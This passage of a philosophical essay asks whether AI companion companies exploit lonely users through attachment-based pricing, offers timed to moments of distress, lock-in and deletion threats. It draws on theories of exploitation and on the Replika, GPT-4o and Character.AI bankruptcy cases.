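This view is useful for judging personalised pricing, which means charging each customer according to what the seller thinks they would pay. Most sellers have to guess from things like location or past purchases. A companion company can see how often a user writes, how late at night, and how upset she was the last time the service went down. She may have told the character that she couldn't cope without it. Published subscription prices like Character.AI's are the same for newcomers and devoted users, but a company could still personalise discounts, bundles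 of credit or the timing of its offers.

Locke's rule that a seller must treat all buyers alike is probably too broad. Few people object to a student discount, even though other customers pay more. The problem is a price that rises with a user's attachment, because the company is then charging for the difficulty of leaving. A uniform price prevents this as long as the company wants new users. If newcomers will pay at most 50 dollars, they won't sign up when everyone is charged 60. But a company that had given up on attracting newcomers could raise the price for everyone who remained. That price would be uniform and still reflect only attachment, so we would need Wertheimer's test to see what was wrong with it.

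Virtual gifts can have much the same effect as personalised prices. Every user may pay the same 10 dollars for a character's new coat, but the most attached users will buy the most coats. Only the company can sell clothes for that character. If many sellers could, the price would probably fall to little more than the cost of designing and copying an image. On Wertheimer's test, gifts may therefore be worse value than the subscription, although a user can decline to buy them and still keep her companion.

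### When the user cannot reasonably refuse

In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman defends a duty not to take excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse. Whether a seller breaches this duty depends on both the size of the seller's gain and the buyer's position.

Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) show why it helps to combine vulnerability and excessive gain in a theory of exploitation. They imagine a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers at about the price other customers pay elsewhere. The hikers are vulnerable and the café profits from them, so this would count as exploitation under a theory based only on vulnerability. That seems wrong, because the café charges far less than the hikers would be willing to pay. A seller who used their thirst to get as much as possible would be exploiting them, because his gain would be excessive. But under a theory based only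 on excessive gain, a shop that overcharges for designer handbags would wrongly count as exploiting its customers, even though they can easily walk away.

Valdman's duty needs a standard for what counts as excessive. The café example suggests the ordinary market price, so Wertheimer's test can supply that standard. On this combined view, the user has little to complain about in her first month. She pays 12 dollars too much, but she isn't attached yet and can cancel without losing anything important. After six months the overcharge is 52 dollars, and refusing to pay means losing the companion.

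Whether she can *reasonably* refuse at that point probably varies from user to user. Someone with close friends and other interests might be sad for a few weeks and then recover, while someone with no one else to talk to might find the loss close to unbearable. Charging them both the same 60 dollars could then exploit the second user and only overcharge the first. We judge other prices in the same way. It is much worse for a pharmacy to triple the price of insulin than the price of sunglasses.

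Emotional upselling matters here because it can make refusing harder. A user can easily turn down a coat in a catalogue, but this is harder if the character has just said how much it was hoping for one. The pitch doesn't make the coat better value, but if it works well enough, the user feels she can't refuse an overpriced extra.

None of these standards counts against designed dependency as such. If a company made a user thoroughly dependent on her companion and kept charging her 8 dollars a month, its terms would be fair by Wertheimer's test, and its gain would not be excessive by Valdman's. Muldoon and Parke's objection to companies profiting from loneliness doesn't depend on the price. On this view, there may also be little wrong with what most users pay now, since the average Talkie payer spends little and MiniMax's margins are thin. If companion companies do overcharge, they probably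 overcharge a small number of very attached users, which wouldn't show up in averages.

### Objections to the market test

One objection is that no competitive market exists for a relationship. Richard notes that in Wertheimer's theory the availability of substitutes keeps prices fair, and that this can't work inside a marriage. If a husband relies unfairly on his wife's unpaid work, it would be strange to describe her complaint as a lack of other men she could have married. Similarly, a user might not see a rival's product as a substitute for her companion, because she has no relationship with it.

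We can reply that the company sells the computing, model and storage that keep the character going, rather than the relationship itself. Several firms could compete to provide these, and in the hypothetical market each of them could run *her* companion with its memories intact. This seems right for the stored history but less convincing for the character's manner, which may depend on a model that only one company has. In that case, nobody knows what a competitive price would be, and the price for newcomers is a better guide.

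Competition may also do less to keep terms fair than it seems. Richard observes that workers compete for jobs, but that once a firm hires them they leave the labour market, and competition no longer governs most of their dealings with the firm. Similarly, the hundreds of companion apps on sale compete for people who haven't chosen one yet. Someone who has talked to the same character for six months has largely left that market, so a low price for newcomers is no evidence that hers is fair.

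Another objection is that knowing more than the other side is often fair. Universities charge students for knowledge that the professors have and the students lack. Ferguson adds that people who invest in gathering information arguably deserve a return on it. It is also often fair to trade with someone who is under pressure. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller doesn't owe her the price she would have paid if she weren't hungry. If this objection is right, Wertheimer was wrong to require that buyers be fully informed and free of pressure.

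The objection succeeds against a strict version of the test, but the company's knowledge is unlike a professor's, which is what the student is paying for. A company that uses a subscriber's confidences to give her better replies is also selling her something useful. If it uses them to work out how much more she would pay, she gets only a higher price. The pressure on her is also much greater than that of a missed lunch, and the company that profits from it decides whether she can take her history elsewhere.

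Critics also ask why a market price should be fair. Ruth Sample, another philosopher of exploitation, complains that Wertheimer never explains this, and Ferguson agrees that the standard needs further justification. For example, a thief who sells a car back to its owner for its market price of $10,000 is not treating her fairly. Ferguson suggests that if market prices are fair, it is because of other good features, such as treating buyers equally and anonymously. That modest defence may be enough here, since a price that doesn't depend on who the buyer is can't rise because she has become attached.

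### What companies would have to do

The clearest requirement is that a company shouldn't charge existing users more than newcomers for the same service. It could still raise prices for everyone when computing becomes more expensive, or charge extra for a long memory that costs more to run. It could also offer a cheap first month, provided that the later price is clear from the start and would pass the market test.

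Companies should also not use signs of attachment, including conversations, hours of use and expressions of distress, to set prices or decide when to offer a purchase. They should also be careful with discounts for people who try to cancel. If a company offers these only to users who seem likely to leave, the most attached users end up paying the most, even though the list price is the same for everyone.

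Portable memory would do the most to reduce lock-in. Users could take their conversations, the character's description and its stored memories to another service in a usable form. The company might then have less reason to invest in good memory, but it could still charge monthly for it as long as users thought it was worth the money. Portability would also provide evidence about disputed prices. If users could move everything to an 8-dollar rival and still chose to pay 60, the company would probably be offering them something better. If most of them left, the extra 52 dollars had been a charge for lock-in. The test wouldn't be perfect, because a character might sound different on another company's model, and some users would pay to avoid that.

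## The view that the wrong lies in profiting from unmet need

Even if a company met every demand about fair terms, critics could still object that it makes its money from lonely people. They care more about the user's situation when she buys than about the price.

Several philosophers agree that someone who treats another person's need mainly as a chance to profit may wrong her, even if she consents and gains. They give different reasons for this and would condemn different practices.

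### Vulnerability, respect and the duty to help

Robert Goodin starts from a duty to protect the vulnerable. He says that exploiting people means "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". On his account, haggling over a used car is fine, but playing for advantage is wrong when the other person has given up bargaining herself, is no match for you or is in no state to bargain, or when your advantage comes from her grave misfortune. A companion user may well have given up bargaining, because people don't usually look for the best terms from someone they are confiding in. The company that runs the character may still be trying to sell them something.

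The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Goodin's four conditions for an exploitable dependency. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, she must depend on that particular supplier, and the supplier must be free to withhold it. A new user can easily try another app, so she doesn't depend on any one supplier. After six months of attachment, her relationship with the app may meet all four conditions.

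Goodin thinks the duty holds whatever made the person vulnerable, so a company can't excuse itself by saying its users were already lonely. But the philosopher Ruth Sample sees a problem in his reasons for the duty. Goodin judges actions by their consequences for vulnerable people, and the consequences of a mutually beneficial deal are good. He therefore seems unable to condemn the sale to a contented subscriber, unless the company ought to have helped her even more.

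Allen Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) avoids this problem because it doesn't base the wrong on the outcome. For Wood, exploiting a person means using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Most of us find this shameful to do and degrading to suffer, and we object to it even when people consent. Wood also thinks it matters how much of the person the exploiter uses. He allows that a trashy film exploits the public's morbid curiosity, but finds it an exaggeration to say that it exploits the public. By the same reasoning, an app that uses a person's bereavement to sell her something uses much more of her than one that uses her taste for pretty outfits.

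Wood denies that exploitation is unjust by definition. If he is right, a company could treat a user badly without violating her rights, and she could reasonably feel used but have no claim to a refund.

Sample's own account is based on respect. She describes three ways we can fail to respect people we deal with: neglecting what they need to live well, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, and trading in some aspect of them that should not be for sale. If a user badly needs comfort, a companion company could do the first by withholding it until she pays.

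The other two criteria, injustice and improper commodification, are harder to apply. Muldoon and Parke blame loneliness partly on the decline of public services, and that decline may be an injustice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zwolinski's example of a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The contractor profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner, and a company that played no part in closing the local community centre seems to be in the same position. The commodification criterion is hard to apply because the company mostly sells its own product, an imitation of affection. It trades in an aspect of the user only when it makes money from what she has confided. Sample later accepted that improper commodification is not exploitation on its own.

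Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, begins with the ordinary duty to help people in need. We can usually choose whom to help and how much, but Snyder thinks the duty becomes more definite once we deal with a particular person. He argues that sweatshop owners must pay their workers enough to cover basic needs. The limits of this duty depend on how much the workers rely on the employer and on what it is reasonable to ask. An employer doesn't have to become poor, but may have to give up luxury. In *Disregard and Dependency*, a reply to a critic, Snyder (2013) explains that the duty arises because the relationship gives the employer an opportunity to disregard a specific person's needs, and that the workers' dependence only limits the duty.

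This is probably the most useful account for companion apps. The company owed the subscriber nothing in particular before she signed up. Now she tells its product every evening how she is, and the company can respond to what she needs or ignore it. Snyder can therefore answer the nonworseness claim by saying that although the company was free not to deal with her, it must not disregard her needs once it does. But a company could escape this duty by turning lonely customers away, which would leave some of them worse off.

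### Whether companionship is a basic need

These accounts have most force if lonely users lack something as important as food or shelter. A basic need is roughly something a person must have to live decently, whatever else she wants from life. Companionship seems to qualify for nearly everyone. Prisons, for example, use solitary confinement to punish people who have already lost their freedom. Sample explains basic needs through Martha Nussbaum's list of what people must be able to do to live well, which includes forming attachments to others. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a World Health Organization report finding that loneliness significantly affects the wellbeing of one person in six. The WHO report also links loneliness to almost 900,000 deaths a year, though some of those people may have been lonely because they were already ill.

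Companionship differs from food in that nobody has to provide it to any particular person. Friendship given only out of duty isn't worth much, so someone who declines to be your friend usually does you no wrong. This doesn't excuse the companies, because they sell a service rather than friendship, and they can provide a little more of that service for a few cents.

It also matters how far an app can meet the need. If it can't meet the need at all, as Muldoon and Parke believe, the exploitation is harmful. If it meets the need completely, the user lacks nothing important while she has the app, and she could complain only about what the company demands for keeping it available. Most contented users are probably somewhere in between. An app can give them a place to talk at two in the morning, but not a person who would notice if they fell ill. The company decides how much of this partial relief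 is free.

### A voice message after bad news

Suppose a woman uses the free version of a companion app. One night she writes that the hospital has called and that her father will probably die this week. The character sends two kind replies. Then a locked voice message appears, with a line saying the character wanted her to hear this in its own voice. It costs 3 dollars to unlock. She pays, listens to 40 seconds of comfort and feels a little better. In the morning she doesn't regret paying.

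Real apps already do something similar. Muldoon and Parke report that apps have sent users unrequested audio messages that they had to pay to hear, with a line about how intimate it felt to send one. Outsiders don't know how often companies time such offers to moments of distress.

Suppose every user pays 3 dollars for a voice message, and rival apps charge the same. Then the woman has no complaint about the price. She knew what she was buying, and it was worth more than 3 dollars to her. If the company wronged her, it did so by how it used her news.

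Goodin could say that she was in no state to bargain and did not know she was supposed to be bargaining. For Wood, the company used her fear for her father to make a sale. Sample could object that the company had comfort ready and withheld it until she paid. On Snyder's account, a duty to give her what she needed would be hard to call unreasonable, because the company knew what that was and could have provided it for a few cents.

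If she had opened the app's shop the next day and bought the same message for 3 dollars, few people would object. Selling to people in distress can't be wrong in itself, since undertakers sell mostly to the bereaved and their work is necessary. But we would think badly of an undertaker who waited for a widow to cry before offering her an oak coffin, because he would be using her distress to make the sale.

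Now suppose the app shows an offer after every tenth message, and her tenth message happens to be the one about her father. The offer is tactless, but the company isn't using her distress to sell anything. Wood probably wouldn't call it exploitation. Goodin might, since he thinks people can exploit others without intending to.

More realistically, a company might train software to increase sales by choosing when to show offers. The software might learn that people buy more after writing about illness or death, even though no employee decided to target them. This seems much closer to the deliberate case than to the accidental one, because the company earns more when its users are upset and could have predicted this.

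A defender might reply that the woman was glad to get the message, so an app that never offered it would have served her worse. But the company could have sent the message free, or told her earlier in the week that voice messages were available. Charging for voice messages on ordinary evenings would still give it a reason to develop them.

### *Cruel companionship* and its evidence

Muldoon and Parke make the fullest recent case that companion apps exploit loneliness. They adapt the idea of "cruel optimism" from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for attachments to things that promise happiness but get in the way of it. They think attachment to a companion can work like this through three mechanisms:

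- The app rewards confiding with constant affirmation, so users come to rely on it to manage their feelings and find it hard to stop.
- The company has full control over the character, and only the user can be hurt.
- An undemanding companion can take the place of more difficult relationships with people, and users lose the skills those relationships require.

Companion AI that profits from unmet need has been said to produce "managed survival", in which users get enough comfort to cope but nothing in their lives improves. Whether this harms a user depends on what she would have done without the app. If she would have made friends, the app has harmed her by keeping her from doing so. If she would have stayed just as lonely, it has helped her a little, and the company has earned money from a problem it had no financial reason to solve.

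Muldoon and Parke's article is theoretical and contains no new data about users. It draws on cultural theory, other researchers' studies, press reports and companies' advertisements. Their evidence is strongest on what companies do. They reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025, and say that Luka, Replika's maker, explicitly targeted lonely men and people who had experienced childhood trauma. Public Citizen also reports that companies market companions as a remedy for loneliness, which makes it hard for them to deny knowing why people use their products.

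Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika characters introducing unsolicited sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. We can't tell from reviews how common this was, but 800 reports are too many to dismiss as a few odd conversations. When Luka briefly removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums about Replika posted suicide-prevention information. Their distress is good evidence that some users were deeply attached, but not that their attachment had made them lonelier.

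The evidence that companions prolong loneliness is weaker. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge research in which companions reduced loneliness, and say the dynamics they describe don't affect every user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with few social contacts who seek emotional support, but people who already feel worse may be more likely to seek that support.

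Companion AI companies' incentive to keep users lonely is a common kind of incentive, since anyone who sells relief from a lasting problem loses business when the problem ends. Dentists have a similar incentive, but they don't encourage tooth decay. The incentive is worrying only if a company can keep people lonely and nothing else restrains it.

### Therapists, bakers and novelists

If it were wrong to profit from unmet need, therapists would be among the worst offenders. A weekly session at $100 costs a client more than $400 a month, while Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use. Bakers also profit from hunger, and novelists earn money from lonely readers. Some novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep them reading.

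Critics of need-based accounts use ordinary sales to argue that taking advantage of someone's need is not always exploitation. McLachlan (2021) points out that we take advantage of people without exploiting them when we ask a stranger for directions or buy food from a baker. The philosopher Stanley Benn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that nobody is exploited by an offer of "what one desperately needs at a fair and reasonable price". Richard Arneson makes the same point about selling a sandwich to a hungry person.

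One reply is that therapists have professional duties to put the client's interests first, keep her confidences and end the treatment when it no longer helps. Companion companies may hear the same confidences without accepting the same duties. But bakers and novelists don't have these duties either, and they aren't exploiting anyone. The difference seems to be what the seller learns about the buyer. A baker doesn't know which customers are lonely, and a novelist writes the same cliffhanger for every reader. A companion can fit its next sentence to a fear the user has just described, so the company selling it needs restraints that a baker doesn't.

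Another reply is that good therapists try to reduce the need they earn from, which explains why we would condemn one who kept a client anxious so that the appointments continued. As a rule for companions this is too strict, because nobody expects friends to try to end your need for friends. The need for company keeps coming back, like hunger, and a baker does nothing wrong by expecting customers to return tomorrow. It would be wrong to add something to the bread that made them hungrier, and Bhargava and Velasquez make a related complaint about addictive social media. So it seems enough to ask that a company that sells AI companions doesn't make the need worse or get in the way of other things that would meet it, as it would if its character sulked when the user went out with friends.

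A third reply is to limit how much a seller may gain from someone's need. This limit could apply even when the person is partly responsible for her need. The encyclopedia describes someone who jumps into the sea, regrets it and asks for rescue. Perhaps the rescuer may charge her more than he could charge someone who fell in by accident, but many people think he still can't charge whatever he likes. Similarly, a company couldn't justify a very high price on the grounds that a user had neglected her friends. But a limit on gain can't explain why a companion company might be doing something wrong when a therapist isn't, since the therapist earns far more per hour.

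The view is therefore more plausible in a narrower form. Profiting from loneliness is not wrong in itself, but it becomes exploitative when a company makes a sale by using a particular person's need, or helps to sustain that need because it is profitable. Arneson could reply that the 3-dollar voice message is manipulative rather than exploitative, since the price was fair. But a seller can take unfair advantage in how he gets a sale as well as in its terms, and here the company also gains from doing so. If the message had been free, sending it might have been insincere, but the company would not have profited from her distress.

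### Why needs do not settle the price

The view is a poor theory of fair prices. The encyclopedia argues that meeting basic needs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair exchange. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and a rich person can pay another rich person far too little for a yacht even though both have everything they need.

The same is true of companion apps. A user with many friends has no unmet need for companionship, but a company that triples her price because she has become attached may still be treating her unfairly. And a very lonely user might pay a fair price of 8 dollars for an app that still leaves her quite lonely. The company wouldn't be exploiting her merely because its product can't do more. Sample allows for this, since she doesn't count a deal as exploitative if no mutually beneficial deal could have met the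 person's needs.

Needs also don't imply any particular price. The encyclopedia gives the example of an apple whose price has to meet the seller's basic needs. The price can't be enough for her to live on for a year, and even a day's living costs would be odd if she sells many apples. A companion company would have the same trouble working out what to charge someone whose need it partly meets.

Another objection concerns incentives. Goodin and Sample think we owe restraint to disadvantaged people whatever the cause of their disadvantage. In *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015), Ferguson argues that such duties create a moral hazard, because people may take more risks if they know someone else will bear part of the cost. People are unlikely to become lonely to get a cheaper app, but if an app gave free voice messages to anyone who mentioned a crisis, some users would learn to mention crises.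 The small loss of revenue would matter less than teaching users that their companion gives them more when they are miserable.

### What the view would change

Companies should stop selling to people at moments of distress. They could use software to detect distress and switch off offers for the rest of the day, but the software would make mistakes, and many users wouldn't want an app to monitor their moods for commercial reasons. A simpler rule would keep every offer out of the conversation. Users could buy voice messages, gifts and subscriptions from a separate page whenever they chose, and the character would never mention them. The company would lose some sales, but mostly ones that depended on the user being distressed.

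Basic support should also be free to everyone, so that nobody has to prove they are suffering. Use wouldn't have to be unlimited, but someone who reaches their daily limit while describing a bereavement should be able to finish the conversation. At half a cent a reply, 40 more replies would cost the company 20 cents. Longer memory, better images and new clothes for the character could remain paid features. Snyder's limit on what it is reasonable to ask matters here, because many of these businesses have thin margins and few paying users. A small developer might be able to afford an occasional longer conversation but not an unlimited free service.

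Finally, companies would have to judge their products by more than time spent and money earned. They could ask users every few months whether they feel less lonely, whether they see other people as often as they would like, and whether the app helps or gets in the way. Some users would leave because they no longer needed the app, and the company would have to count that as a success. It couldn't count every departure that way, since people also leave because the product is bad. It also shouldn't assume that a user who prefers her companion to a busier social life has made a mistake. It would have to ask her what she wants from the app and check from time to time whether she is getting it.

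## The view that the wrong lies in power over the user

Some philosophers think exploitation is wrong because one side uses its power over the other to enrich itself. A companion company could have this kind of power over a user even if it charged a fair price and never tried to sell her anything when she was in distress. It could still change her companion's personality overnight, start charging for its memory or shut it down.

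### Power, reasons and enrichment

In *How exploiters dominate* (2019), the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as domination for self-enrichment. His account starts with someone who has power over another person and is disposed to use it. This alone isn't wrong, since doctors have power over patients and coaches over athletes.

For Vrousalis, whether one person dominates another depends on why the weaker one does what the stronger one wants. A patient takes her medicine because it will make her better. Her doctor may help her see this, but her reason doesn't depend on the doctor's power. A walker who hands his wallet to a highwayman has no reason to do so except that the highwayman has a gun and is ready to use it. The highwayman dominates the walker because he has made his own power the walker's reason for acting. If he lowers the gun without taking the wallet,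 he has still dominated the walker but gained nothing. Domination becomes exploitation when the weaker person enriches the stronger one as a result.

In Vrousalis's main example, a woman is stuck in a pit in the desert. One passer-by offers to pull her out if she will work for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life. Another offers the same deal for $1. She has a choice of employers and takes the better offer, which leaves her far better off than in the pit. Vrousalis still thinks the man who pulls her out exploits her, because he gets her to serve him through the power his rope gives him.

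Vrousalis (2013) uses a similar example of a pit in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* to explain what makes one person vulnerable to another. People stuck in the pit are in danger from mudslides whether or not anyone is standing above them. Once someone above has a rope and could easily throw it, they are also vulnerable to him. His conditions for vulnerability are close to Goodin's, but Vrousalis counts anything a person requires to flourish as a need, even if she could live decently without it. His view can therefore cover an attached user with plenty of friends, which is difficult for a view based on basic needs.

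Vrousalis writes mainly about workers, and in economic relationships he measures exploitation by the labour that one side gives without return. Subscribers give money instead. But he allows that someone who sells a kidney can be exploited without giving any labour, so his general definition could cover subscribers, though he doesn't discuss them.

### Wrong at a fair price

The wages in the pit example are terrible, so it can't show that exploitation is possible on fair terms. Vrousalis thinks such exploitation is possible, because he denies that exploitation has to be unfair. A companion app provides a clearer test of his claim.

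Suppose a user pays 8 dollars a month, the same as rivals charge. The company then announces that it will delete each companion unless its user pays for the next year by Friday. A year costs 96 dollars, which is still 8 dollars a month. She had planned to keep paying monthly because she isn't sure she will want the app next summer, but on Thursday she pays for the year.

The price passes Wertheimer's test, the company didn't wait until she was in distress, and she prefers paying to losing her companion. But she paid for the year because the company could delete the companion and had said it would. If she had chosen the annual plan because she was sure she would use it, the company would have earned the same 96 dollars without dominating her.

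Someone who thinks the wrong lies in unfair terms could reply that the deadline is an unfair term. That may be right, but the obvious reason it would be unfair is that the company is using its hold over her.

Like a gym that locks out former members, a companion company may surely stop generating replies for a user who stops paying, since replies cost it money. But storing the text of her conversations costs very little, so the threat to delete it is useful to the company mainly because it makes her pay.

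In the 2013 article, Vrousalis says that domination involves a disrespectful use of power. To recognise it, he suggests imagining the people involved talking openly and asking whether the stronger side could give its reasons without cause for shame. A company could tell users that it was raising prices because computing had become more expensive. Explaining that it chose a deadline because people panic at the thought of deletion would be much more embarrassing.

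A company can also take advantage of its power without threatening anyone. Vrousalis points out that a playground bully benefits from his power when other children obey him to avoid a beating. If users have seen a company delete other people's companions, some may renew for fear of losing their own.

Vulnerability isn't always bad, and Vrousalis thinks mutual vulnerability is part of love. Friends can hurt each other, so each has some reason to be careful. The companion user may feel she is in a relationship like that, but the company can take away something she loves, while she can only withhold a few dollars a month.

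Vrousalis also thinks that people can give informed consent to being exploited. His survey of theories of exploitation, *Exploitation: A primer* (2018), gives the example of Charlotte, who is in love with Werther and gives him everything she has. Werther doesn't love her, but he enjoys the attention and keeps the gifts. Vrousalis thinks Werther exploits her even though her consent is free, rational and informed. A user who keeps buying clothes for a character that seems delighted with them is in a somewhat similar position. But Charlotte ends up poor, so her case doesn't show that a company exploits a user who spends what she can afford and is happier for it.

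### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

Three companies have shown how much control they have over relationships that users value, though they did not all profit from using it.

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, including for people who had paid for a romantic companion. In late March, after weeks of protest, it let users return to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February. Luka had no obvious financial reason to remove a feature that people were paying for. The episode shows that Luka had power over its users, but under Vrousalis's account, the removal would be exploitative only if Luka had used it to get something from them.

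OpenAI's GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that some people used as a companion. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Within days it restored the older model, but only for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January, so even paying users had about two weeks to prepare.

The return of GPT-4o is closer to exploitation on this view. Someone who had used it for free and then subscribed to get it back was paying because OpenAI could withhold it. In OpenAI's defence, the model cost money to run, and the company probably hadn't removed it to sell subscriptions. Vrousalis thinks people can exploit others unintentionally, so a lack of bad motives wouldn't fully clear OpenAI. But charging for something expensive to provide seems much easier to justify than charging to keep a text file.

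Character.AI's users risked losing the whole service when its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that subscriptions would continue and that they could export their data. The platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid for it.

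Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid for the platform, $10 million in cash. The company had been registered only the day before Character.AI selected it, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The sale would include private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, and the draft agreement didn't restrict what the buyer could do with them. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

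Smirks and Pangs won the auction by bidding more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that the buyer would keep the platform running and that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

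For seven weeks, people who talked to a character every day didn't know whether anyone would buy the platform. This was hard on them, but a company doesn't exploit its users by running out of money. The sale creates a different risk, because a new owner that has spent over $32 million will want to earn it back. It will have the same control over the characters as the old owner, but it didn't build the relationship with users or make the original promises to them. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but users have no say in whether it keeps to them, except by leaving.

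### Selling continued access

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, argue that control of this kind is central to the business. In their view, companion platforms mainly sell continuity. Users have to keep paying for access to the relationship, so the platforms make money from their reliance on it.

The paper, published in April 2026, is based on interviews with 20 adults who had used companions for four months to five years. The researchers found them through Reddit communities about AI companionship. Many recognised risks such as emotional dependency but carried on, and tried to manage the risks themselves by limiting their use or accepting that they had little privacy. The interviewees felt that platforms avoided responsibility when something went wrong, and wanted governments neither to ban companions nor to leave the industry alone. Eom and colleagues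 conclude that responsibility "runs inversely to control", because companies decide what happens to a companion while users cope with the results.

They also distinguish apps built for companionship from general chatbots that people use as companions. A company like Luka has a financial reason to preserve relationships because they are its product, while OpenAI may end one as a side effect of simplifying its range of models. The distinction is sensible, but Luka removed erotic roleplay anyway, so the incentive doesn't reliably protect users.

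The interviews are good evidence of how thoughtful, committed users see their position, but they can't establish how companies make money. The claim about continuity is also too general. It fits a subscriber who pays for a companion's long memory, but Talkie earns most of its revenue from ads, which people see whether or not they are attached to a character.

Selling continuity is also not wrong in itself. Companies that store family photographs do it too. For Vrousalis, the important question is whether a user pays because she enjoys the conversations or because the company could take her companion away. Most attached users probably pay for both reasons. One way to tell which matters more is to ask whether a user would still renew this month if she knew the company would keep her companion safe until she returned. If she would, the company's power over her isn't the main reason she pays.

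### Arneson's sandwich

Arneson's example of a hungry customer is a problem for this view as well as for the view based on need. A café owner sees that she is hungry and sells her a sandwich at the normal price. He profits from her hunger and would have kept the sandwich if she hadn't paid, but he has done nothing wrong. Arneson concludes that using someone's vulnerability is not wrong when the terms are fair. If so, the man with the rope acts wrongly only because he demands a lifetime of work for a few minutes' effort, and the idea of domination does not help explain the wrong.

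A domination theorist can reply that the café owner is like the doctor. The customer buys the sandwich because she is hungry and it is good to eat, not because of his power over her. She could go to the café next door. Similarly, someone new to companion apps subscribes because she likes the conversations, and she could easily have them somewhere else.

The reply is weaker if there is only one café for miles. The customer then depends on the owner, but he still doesn't exploit her if he charges the normal price. The domination theorist could appeal to Vrousalis's test and say that the café owner has nothing to hide, because he can tell her that the ingredients cost him 4 dollars and he has rent to pay. The man with the rope has no such explanation for his demand. But Arneson could answer that the demand is shameful only because it is so unfair.

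The Friday deadline is a better case for the domination theorist, because the price is normal and the company would still struggle to justify the deadline. The café owner charges for something he made, whereas the company threatens to destroy something in order to sell her a longer subscription than she wanted. So Arneson seems right that selling people what they need at a fair price is innocent, but his example doesn't cover the narrower wrong of getting someone to pay through fear of a loss that the seller has no good reason to impose.

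One might call this coercion rather than exploitation, but that depends on whether she has a right to her companion's memory, since threatening to withhold something the company was free to delete may not count as coercion. The domination theorist can object to the deadline without first deciding who owns the memory. But this view gives little reason to object to a flat subscription that users can cancel without losing anything they have built up.

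### How people use the word

Some philosophers think exploitation involves both power and unfair gain. Ferguson argues that single-factor theories are inadequate and defends a two-factor theory. In *Exploitation, Solidarity, and Dignity*, Gilabert thinks that exploiters use their greater power to get others to benefit them more than they ought to. On a combined view, the clearest case of exploitation would be a company raising a user's price once she was too attached to leave.

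The study of mug sales by Ferguson and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Political Science*, suggests that most people think about exploitation in this combined way. In more than 23,000 ratings, unequal gains and monopoly power both mattered, and each strengthened the other's effect. The researchers also varied whether there were unmet basic needs, an earlier injustice, or disrespect. Power that came from an injustice made a sale seem especially exploitative, while disrespectful attitudes and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, and the public gave more to unequal outcomes and disrespect. *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, the researchers' article in Jacobin, adds that participants on the political left and right largely agreed.

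These results count against any theory that claims to capture the ordinary meaning of "exploitation" with only one of the two factors. If people cared only about how the gains were divided, monopoly power shouldn't have made a difference on its own, unless they assumed that monopolists treat buyers badly in ways the scenario didn't mention. The weak effect of disrespect need not count against Vrousalis, even though he includes disrespect in his definition of domination. By disrespect he means using power in a way that the powerful couldn't openly defend, which a polite seller can still do.

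None of this establishes which theory of the wrong is correct, because common opinion can be mistaken. For centuries, many Christians thought it was sinful to charge interest on a loan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and few people now defer to them on that. Agreement about mugs may also not extend to companions, because the scenarios didn't involve anything a person had confided in for months. Researchers could test this by varying the price of a companion app and whether users could take their companion elsewhere.

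### What companies would have to do

On this view, a company can avoid exploiting users by reducing its power over them or committing not to use that power for profit. Lowering prices would not be enough, because the company could delete a cheap companion just as easily.

Companies should give users reasonable notice before removing a model, a major feature or a character. Two weeks is short for someone who has talked to the same character every day for a year. Three months would give her time to try the replacement, save what she wants to keep and get used to the change. A company should be able to act at once if a character is encouraging people to hurt themselves, but it should then explain what it changed and why.

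Portable memory would weaken the company's power over users and reduce lock-in. Character.AI's decision to let people download their data during the bankruptcy was useful, but they can't keep talking to a character unless another app can run it from the old chats. Even then the character might sound different, so users would have good reason to want more notice before the original model disappears.

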